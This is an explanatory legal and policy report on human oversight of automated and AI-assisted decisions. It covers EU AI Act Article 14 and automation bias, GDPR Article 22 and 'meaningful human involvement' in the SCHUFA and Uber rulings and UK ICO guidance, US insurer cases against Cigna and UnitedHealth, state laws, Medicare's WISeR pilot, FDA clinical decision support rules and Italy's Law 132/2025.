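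Even if the awareness clause, Article 14(4)(b), requires only a warning, the rest of Article 14 still applies. A company could satisfy that clause with a good warning and still breach Article 14(1) if its interface made errors almost impossible to notice. Article 14(1) therefore seems a firmer basis for requiring better design than stretching the word "aware".

Neither provision helps with systems that Article 6(3) exempts from the high-risk label. Laux and Ruschemeier object that software can sway an official even when its provider describes it as mere support. One of the exemption's conditions requires "proper human review", which partly answers their objection, but Article 14 does not require the provider of an exempt system to help the reviewer resist the bias.

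### Who is responsible for the nurse's mistake?

Suppose the triage screen shows the suggested level in large red type before the nurse has entered anything. The nurse is at the end of a double shift, and the hospital gives him 40 seconds per patient. He accepts a level 4 for a woman who is having a heart attack.

Automation bias can arise from both the screen, which the provider designs, and the workload, which the hospital sets as deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's division of duties does not match these causes. Article 14 names automation bias but binds only the provider, while Article 26(2) binds the deployer but doesn't mention the bias. They propose reading the two together, so that the "necessary" training and support include whatever the deployer can do to make its staff aware of the bias.

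This is a reasonable reading, and the instructions for use may make it easier to apply. If the company's instructions require two minutes per patient, the hospital's 40 seconds would probably breach its duty to follow them. If the instructions contain nothing about time, the hospital can say it carried out every measure the company identified. A careful regulator would have to ask whether the company should have foreseen the pressure in emergency departments, since Article 14 also covers foreseeable misuse.

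Companies could exploit this by writing instructions too demanding for any hospital to follow. The Act partly protects against this, because a measure left to the deployer must be "appropriate" for the deployer to carry out. In the example, both organisations may well be in breach.

### How could anyone prove a breach?

A patient's lawyer would struggle to show that automation bias caused one wrong decision, because the nurse might have chosen the same level without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that psychologists normally establish such a bias by running experiments and studying many decisions, and that re-enacting a hospital's process afterwards would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions, the warnings staff received and the times in the logs. If the logs show that the nurse confirmed each level within two seconds,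 an expert could reasonably doubt that he had examined any of the patients.

The right answer may also be uncertain. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider of hiring software treats it as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the provider's test. The employer may still judge the result fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't oblige anyone to use the provider's threshold. In triage, doctors may disagree about whether a patient in severe pain but no danger should wait. If the nurse moves a patient forward and the patient recovers quickly, nobody may ever know whether the patient needed to be seen sooner.

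These obstacles are serious in a lawsuit over one patient, but they matter less if a regulator asks the provider how it knew that nurses could oversee the system. Before selling the software, the provider could run a trial using past cases in which doctors now agree on the right level, with some wrong suggestions inserted. The trial would measure how often nurses using that design catch wrong suggestions and how often they override correct ones. It would not prove how nurses perform in a particular hospital at 4 a.m., but a provider that had done no testing would have little evidence that oversight is effective.

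### Do the duties already ask too much?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. She dismisses the changes in the July 2026 Digital Omnibus as "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave the EU more time.

Her description of the Omnibus is largely right on human oversight. The Commission's updated edition shows no change to Article 14, so for now providers have a later deadline for the same duty. The burden on deployers is also considerable. A small hospital that buys the triage software must train and appoint overseers, monitor the system, store logs, inform patients and perhaps complete an impact assessment.

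But the amount of work is a poor guide to how much protection it provides. The hospital could complete all those tasks without anyone measuring whether its nurses catch errors. The case for cutting paperwork that nobody uses is much stronger than the case for dropping tests of the oversight itself. FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, found in 2025 that many providers rely on human oversight to reduce risks, although overseers may trust the system too much or miss its mistakes. If a company's safety case depends on a nurse, it is fair to ask for evidence that the nurse can catch the system's errors.

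### What the draft standard would add

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support EU law. A system that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law, but only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, as the Commission explains in its request for the AI standards. This presumption can cover only the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so it would help the triage company with Articles 13 and 14 but not the hospital with Articles 26 and 27.

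The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3:2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary from a European standards project, describes it as applying to all sectors and intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It will therefore probably contain little specific to emergency departments or elections.

The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, shows that the draft addresses several of the open questions. It divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It includes clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overloaded overseers, and on cases where nobody could intervene in real time. Another clause limits the risk that may remain when a provider leaves measures to the deployer, which suggests that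 providers will not be free to pass every problem to deployers such as hospitals.

The draft also has separate clauses on "awareness of automation bias" and "testing for automation bias". In 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier suggested that such testing might be the best possible approach, but they expected standards bodies to be reluctant to require it for every high-risk system. The heading suggests that the drafters have at least considered testing, but it doesn't show whether testing is compulsory, what counts as a pass, or whether the people tested must resemble real users. The two clauses together take up less than a page, compared with about two pages for the rules on remote biometric identification. This leaves little room for the detailed checklist of causes and remedies that Laux and Ruschemeier proposed as another option.

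DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. The standards bodies still have to agree on a final text, which will have legal effect only once it is cited in the Official Journal. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the quality-management standard was cited there on 14 October.

If standards are late, the Commission can fall back on common specifications. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes an October proposal that would clarify when the Commission can use them and set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests.

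### Who writes the standards

The committee that writes the standard will largely decide whether "testing for automation bias" means a trial with nurses or a short note in a file. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objected to how such committees work. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* summarises the group's complaint. The standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings, and the Commission has allegedly failed to ensure a balance of interests.

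The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions, so her inquiry concerned the Commission and not the standards bodies, which are private. In a letter of 30 April 2026, she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require those bodies to be more open (Anjinho, 2026).

The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions. Her office announced the request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around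 development of EU standards for AI* (2026), seven weeks after the public comment period on the human oversight draft had ended.

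## What makes a person's involvement in a decision meaningful in law?

European courts and regulators have been assessing the role of human reviewers since well before the AI Act. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

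There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For sensitive data, which include data on health and political opinions, an organisation can rely only on explicit consent or on a law that serves a substantial public interest.

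Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human contact with a decision took it outside the article, an organisation could escape the article by having somebody click "approve". Regulators responded with the idea of meaningful human involvement, which is involvement real enough that the law does not treat the decision as solely automated.

Article 22 does not depend on the AI Act's high-risk label, so it can apply to some systems that Article 14 does not cover. Signature-matching software for postal votes is probably not high-risk, but Article 22 could apply if the software rejected ballots without anyone looking at them, because that would affect a legal right.

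### More than a token gesture

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, revised the main guidelines on Article 22 (WP251) in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them. The guidelines are not binding, but most later tests repeat their standard. Human oversight of the decision must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data.

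WP251 warns organisations against fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people but has no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The guidelines also tell organisations to record in their data protection impact assessment how far humans are involved in a decision and at what stage.

The test works as a threshold. If a machine alone refuses a patient's application, the patient has a right under Article 22 to ask for human intervention. Even a poor review by an official removes that right if the review is genuine, although other laws may still allow an appeal. Organisations therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their reviewers' involvement is meaningful, and regulators have good reason to ask for proof.

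### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered what happens when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

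The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. The lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have had no duty to do so if only the lender's action counted as a decision.

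Under the judgment, what a reviewer does in practice matters more than their title. A loan officer with full power to ignore a score might still draw strongly on it. But the Court did not say how much reliance is too much, and a threshold taken from lending may not suit a hospital, where a doctor has much more information than a single score.

It is also easiest to apply where two organisations are involved, such as a company that scores applicants for several health insurers. When a hospital calculates and uses its own scores, there is no second organisation, so the only question is whether its staff's involvement is real.

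### Reviewers whom a court did not believe in

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this question in April 2023, in a case where Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees on a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that the review was much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had.

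In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court applied Article 22 to Ola's automated use of profiles, including fraud-probability scores, to allocate rides. It ordered the company to explain how the system worked.

Uber had people in the process, but the ruling shows that their presence was not enough. The lack of evidence about what they did counted against the company. A hospital that could produce only a list of reviewers' names would be in a similar position.

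In a later, simpler case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The authority relied on the "complete absence of human intervention", according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The company told Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human reviews. If the courts accept that some reviews took place, they will have to judge the quality of those reviews, as the appeal court did in 2023.

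### The British test

Under the United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

The Act also loosened the rules. Organisations may now make many significant decisions by machine alone, provided that they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, describing this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

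The prohibition still largely applies in medicine. If a decision relies even partly on health data or other sensitive data, an organisation may automate it fully only with the person's explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A British hospital's decision could therefore be unlawful if its reviewers' involvement turns out not to be meaningful and neither exception applies.

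Parliament did not define meaningful involvement, but it gave ministers the power to specify, with its approval, cases that do or do not count. A government could use this power to specify either that quick approvals from a list are meaningful or that they are not.

The same section of the Act contains a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an analyst could have intervened but never did. Because Parliament wrote both tests into one section, a hospital would struggle to argue that an opportunity to intervene is enough.

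Most of the detail is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that the regulator updated on 31 March. It expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
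- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria are not exhaustive, and they apply to every decision. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The person must also act before the organisation applies the decision. An audit of last month's refusals may be good oversight, but it does not make those refusals human decisions. Similarly, if the election clerk's "mismatch" marks take effect at midnight, the ones he has not reviewed by then are automated, even if he reviewed the others carefully.

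Designing the system does not count either, because designers work long before anyone applies it to a particular person. Entering the data that the system then evaluates also does not count. The ICO does accept that involvement is meaningful when a personnel manager reviews clocking-in records that a system has flagged and then decides whether to issue a warning. The manager can understand those records without help. A prediction drawn from hundreds of variables is much harder to question, which is presumably why Parliament singled out profiling.

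The ICO's guidance is not yet settled. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026) explains that it will inform a statutory code of practice. Courts will have to take that code into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In mid-November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO's draft impact assessment for the guidance (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

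### Would the EU's data omnibus change Article 22?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR itself, separately from the Digital Omnibus on AI. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Member states have resisted that part. By March 2026, a first compromise text in the Council appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, describes a second text that keeps the prohibition and its exceptions but clarifies when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. Under this text, an organisation would not have to show that only a machine could take the decision.

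That would help a company that wants to automate decisions its staff could also make. The effect in healthcare should be smaller, because the contract exception alone does not permit automated decisions based on health data. None of these changes would define meaningful human involvement, and the word "solely" would stay, along with the guidelines and judgments that interpret it.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and Article 22 could still change in those talks.

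### What "proper" review adds

The AI Act sets its own test in the Article 6(3) filter. Exempt software that looks for inconsistencies in past decisions can change one of them only after "proper human review". The European Commission expects this review to be meaningful and comprehensive, so the reviewer should weigh the software's result together with the elements of the original assessment. The software must also provide information about any discrepancy it flags.

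Suppose an official refused someone publicly funded home care, and software flags the refusal as unusual. From the flag alone, the reviewer would know only that something might be wrong. To support a proper review, the software would have to show how the refusal differs from earlier decisions, for example that officials approved most applicants with similar needs. The reviewer could then look for a good reason for the difference, such as a relative who already provides the care.

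WP251 calls for the reviewer to consider the data, and the Commission also expects the software to make any difference between its output and the official's view understandable. But the Commission's passage is still a draft and concerns a narrow exemption, so treating it as a general definition of meaningful review would go too far.

### Two scholarly accounts

Legal tests mostly list features of a good review. Philosophers have tried to explain why those features matter.

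In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective: sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. The election clerk has causal power if clearing a "mismatch" mark sends the ballot on to be counted. He has access to knowledge if he can see both signatures. Exhaustion could undermine his self-control. His intentions are fitting if he is trying to find errors rather than just finish the queue.

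The condition about intentions has no clear counterpart in WP251 or the ICO's criteria, which is understandable because an inspector cannot see what a clerk wants. A rule about incentives would address much the same problem, and an inspector can check whether the office pays the clerk by the envelope.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, sets two conditions for such control. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under "tracing", one must be able to trace an outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

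A system could meet both conditions without anyone approving each decision. Software that sorts emergency calls might respond correctly to every fact that doctors think relevant, and a well-informed medical director might answer for its results. Under the ICO's criteria, its individual decisions would still be automated. The two tests serve different purposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether people control a system and can answer for it, while Article 22 protects someone who may want a person to consider their particular case. For Article 22's purpose, the ICO is right to disregard the designers, because they know nothing about the individual patient.

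### Six criteria

Taken together, these sources support six criteria, though not equally.

| Criterion | Who supports it | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | WP251, the ICO, Sterz and colleagues | Sterz and colleagues include power over the system's effects, not just over one result |
| Competence | WP251, the Amsterdam court, the ICO, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The ICO asks for knowledge of the system itself; for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the competent person may be a designer |
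| Information | WP251, the ICO, the European Commission, Sterz and colleagues | The Commission also requires the software to provide information on discrepancies |
| Time | The ICO, in part | The ICO fixes when the review must happen, not how long it should last |
| Independence | Sterz and colleagues, through self-control and fitting intentions | The legal sources treat it mainly as a matter of authority |
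| Actual effect on outcomes | WP251, SCHUFA, the ICO | SCHUFA depends on how strongly people follow a score in practice; the ICO also asks whether the reviewer could change the result |

Among the criteria for meaningful involvement, authority and information have the firmest support, while time has surprisingly little given how much the other criteria depend on it. A reviewer can hardly consider all the relevant data in ten seconds, so a court could infer a minimum review time from WP251, but nobody has set one. The lack of a minimum matters for insurers whose doctors sign refusals in bulk.

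The legal sources also contain little on independence. The ICO came close to addressing it in 2019, when it advised that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). This protects reviewers from reprisals by their managers, but not from the system's influence on their own judgement, which is harder to remove.

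### A nurse who sees only a risk score

A hospital might have a limited number of places in a home-monitoring programme for heart failure and use software to score every patient from 0 to 100. Each morning a nurse receives a list of the patients who scored above 80, with their scores and an "approve" button, and she may remove names. The decision is likely to count as significant in law, since the ICO gives access to medical interventions as an example.

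The reviewer's authority is incomplete, because she can remove patients but cannot add them. Her lack of information is the decisive problem. She sees only a score, 83, so she cannot consider the relevant data or make much use of her competence in heart failure, and more time would not change that. If she approves nearly every name, the hospital is in effect drawing strongly on the score.

A court would probably find that the software makes these decisions alone. The hospital would then need each patient's explicit consent or a suitable legal basis, with safeguards. The finding would be different if she had just examined the patient or had the notes open beside the score, because she could then form her own view.

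The hospital could give her the patient's record, the main factors behind the score and a list of the software's known weaknesses. That would fix the review of patients who score above 80. But the software would still turn away a patient who scores 62 without anyone seeing the name, and most of the unfair refusals may be among such patients. The ICO's view is that a person must be involved in every decision, so somebody would have to consider those patients too, or the hospital would have to treat their exclusion as an automated decision.

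### Does a low override rate prove rubber-stamping?

Suppose the nurses at each of two hospitals review 1,000 recommendations and change ten. At one hospital the software made ten errors, and the nurses found them all. At the other it made 100, so the nurses missed at least 90. The override rate is 1% at both hospitals, so an inspector who saw only that rate could not tell which nurses had missed errors.

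It makes sense to judge "actual effect on outcomes" by whether a nurse reviewing a recommendation would have noticed if it were wrong, and whether her objection would then have changed the result. The phrase cannot mean that a reviewer must change a certain share of results, because then improving the software would make the same careful nurse's involvement less meaningful, and a hospital could pass the test by telling its staff to overrule good recommendations now and then.

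A low rate of disagreement is still a good reason to investigate. In its 2019 advice, the ICO told organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions may in effect be solely automated. Under this advice, routine agreement is suspicious only when there is no other evidence of a real review.

An organisation could show that a reviewer assessed cases herself by producing notes that mention facts missing from the software's output, a record of which data she opened, or a test in which she caught planted errors. Notes that repeat "agree with score" 990 times would not show this. The Uber ruling suggests that the organisation bears the consequences if it has no better evidence, which seems fair, since it chose the reviewers and could have kept the records.

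## What must a clinician decide when AI is used in diagnosis or insurance?

US health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Many states have long required a doctor to review such refusals, and patients are now suing insurers over how much of that review the doctors did.

### Cigna: 300,000 refusals in 100 hours

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx used by Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis, and software picked out the claims that did not match. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

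According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with about 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

PxDx was meant partly to save doctors' time. A former executive who helped create it explained that reviewing a cheap claim could cost more than paying it, so Cigna had paid many of them. The software made it worthwhile to refuse them. A rule requiring a real review of each claim would therefore slow the process and also remove the financial reason for many of these refusals.

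One patient, himself a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test had found a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled for the patient seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that its reviews come after treatment, so they never keep anyone from getting care. A denied claim can still leave a patient with an unexpected bill.

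Patients sued Cigna in California, where a law that predates the current AI rules lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors made the final click. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide, and the judge found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plans' plain language. The judge added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

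At this stage, a judge asks only whether the patients have a plausible claim, not whether Cigna broke the law (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and ruled that three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

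The case has since moved slowly. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two remaining named patients and Cigna agreed in August 2026 on a schedule under which the patients would ask in late October to represent a wider class. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### UnitedHealth: who decides when rehabilitation ends?

UnitedHealth's nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, writes that the insurer paid for about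 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The staff here allegedly had time to look at patients, unlike Cigna's doctors, but were not free to disagree with the tool's prediction. Potter, a critic of the industry, cites internal documents that set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. The patients say that staff who did not follow the prediction could lose their jobs. UnitedHealth disputes that the tool makes coverage decisions, and told the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need.

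Reports of the case often mention a misleading "90% error rate". The patients allege that over 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, but also, according to Potter, that only about 0.2% of refused patients appeal, or two in every 1,000. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong. Because so few patients appeal, appeals are a poor substitute for a careful first decision.

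The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) held that federal Medicare law displaced most of the patients' state-law claims. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's own documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. If the company had promised less, the patients might have had no case. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reported that a Kentucky judge let similar claims against another insurer, Humana, go ahead.

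In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations, and on what its internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth need not disclose the source code. That seems sensible, because the code would show how the software arrived at an estimate of 19 days but not whether an employee could safely recommend 25.

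On 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The case is not expected to be ready for trial before December 2027, so a court will not decide for some time who or what made these decisions.

### What the new state laws require

California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own laws that year. All five laws restrict how insurers refuse care as medically unnecessary, but they set different requirements for the reviewer.

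| State law | Who must decide | What the decision must rest on | Independence and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issues | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | The state may inspect the software, and the insurer must review its performance periodically |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director, case by case | No list of records | The director must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
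| Maryland HB 820 | Software may not refuse, delay or change care, or replace the provider's role | The patient's history and circumstances, not group data alone | The insurer must review the software at least quarterly, and the state may inspect it |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or changing care | No separate list for AI-assisted decisions | The insurer must disclose that it uses AI |
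| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | No separate list for AI-assisted decisions | The state may audit the system at any time |

California's law comes closest to describing an actual review. A doctor who sees only a mismatch between two codes has not considered the patient's history, even if she spends a long time on the case. Nebraska's law is the weakest, because an insurer could argue that AI is no longer the "sole" basis for a decision once a doctor has read one line of the file.

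Texas appears to go furthest, because its definition of an automated decision system includes software that only suggests or recommends a conclusion. If software recommends a refusal and a doctor agrees, the software has arguably made part of the decision. But the law still allows software for administrative support, and insurers will probably say that this includes flagging a claim for a doctor's attention.

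Arizona's legislators removed AI from their bill before passing it, which may make the law more durable. The duty applies to every refusal for lack of medical necessity, so an insurer gains nothing by arguing, as Cigna does, that its system is not an algorithm. Arizona is also the only one of the five to explicitly require independent judgement, a criterion mostly missing from the European tests of meaningful involvement.

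None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, while state deadlines for answering requests pressure reviewers to work faster. A minimum would be crude, since some refusals are obvious, but a regulator with the power to audit could at least ask for the average review time, and even a non-expert could tell that an average of 1.2 seconds is too short.

The restrictions mainly concern refusals, delays and changes to care, so an insurer can generally let software approve requests without a person. The California law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which could be read to cover approvals, but the prohibition beside it names only denying, delaying or modifying care. Treating approvals and refusals differently makes sense because a wrong refusal can leave a sick person untreated, while a wrong approval usually costs money. But some unnecessary treatments are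 harmful, and a doctor who sees only the requests that software did not approve will miss them.

Many patients are outside these laws. Most Americans with insurance through an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules. Federal law also displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage. In July 2026 an appeals court threw out state-law claims about how UnitedHealthcare markets its Medicare Advantage plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*).

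### Medicare's rules and the WISeR pilot

Under federal rules that took effect in 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers must base their decisions on the individual patient's condition and history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. If an insurer expects to refuse a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field must review it first. Approvals do not need this review.

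The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said in February 2024 that its rules allow an algorithm to help with a decision, but that a prediction of how long a patient will need care cannot by itself justify ending that care. Before ending care, the insurer has to check the patient's current condition. On this reading, an insurer could use an estimate of 19 days to schedule a reassessment on day 19 but not to stop paying on that day.

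Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval in advance. Potter reports fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 CMS began to change this with a six-year pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington), technology companies use AI to review requests for selected services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Software can support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any decision not to pay.

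The weak point is the reviewing clinicians' independence. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, so a company that employs the clinicians earns more when they refuse more often. CMS adjusts the payments for quality and audits the companies' decisions, which should discourage careless refusals, but the audits have to be good enough to outweigh a direct financial incentive. A flat fee per review would make the clinicians' independence much more credible.

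### When a doctor can check the software's reasons

In diagnosis, by contrast, the clinician usually sees the patient in person, and she clearly makes the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, instead asks whether she can check the AI's advice.

Under a 2016 amendment to federal law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

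- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines;
- it supports or advises health professionals, not patients;
- it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and shows the guideline it followed, the patient's kidney function and an allergy that ruled out the usual drug. The program may escape device regulation because the doctor can check each step against the record and her own knowledge. It would not escape regulation if it displayed only the drug's name. Software that draws a box around a shadow on a chest scan would also be regulated, however clear its explanation, because it analyses an image.

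FDA guidance says that, to meet the last condition, a maker should tell the doctor what the software is for, which patients it suits, what data it used, how well it performed in validation, and whether any of the patient's data are missing. The maker should also explain the software's logic in plain language. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this condition because the FDA treats time to review as part of what makes oversight possible, and the doctor would not have it.

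The FDA relaxed part of the guidance in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it expected exempt software to offer several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This means developers don't have to add bad options to a list for legal reasons. But a single recommendation is easier for a doctor to accept without thinking, because there are no listed alternatives to compare it with.

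Human review carries much more legal weight under the American test than under the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a listed use stays high-risk even if a person reviews the output. In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation if doctors are able to review its output. The maker has to make that review possible, but does not have to show that doctors carry it out or catch errors when they do.

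That is defensible for the antibiotic program, whose reasoning follows a published guideline. It is harder to defend for software built on a large language model, which can write a fluent justification that does not reflect how it produced its answer. A doctor who checks that justification may not be checking the actual basis for the recommendation.

### Italy leaves the decision to the doctor

Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, describes AI in healthcare as support for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, and leaves the decision "always" to members of the medical profession. Patients have a right to know that AI is being used. The systems must be reliable, and must be verified and updated periodically to keep errors low.

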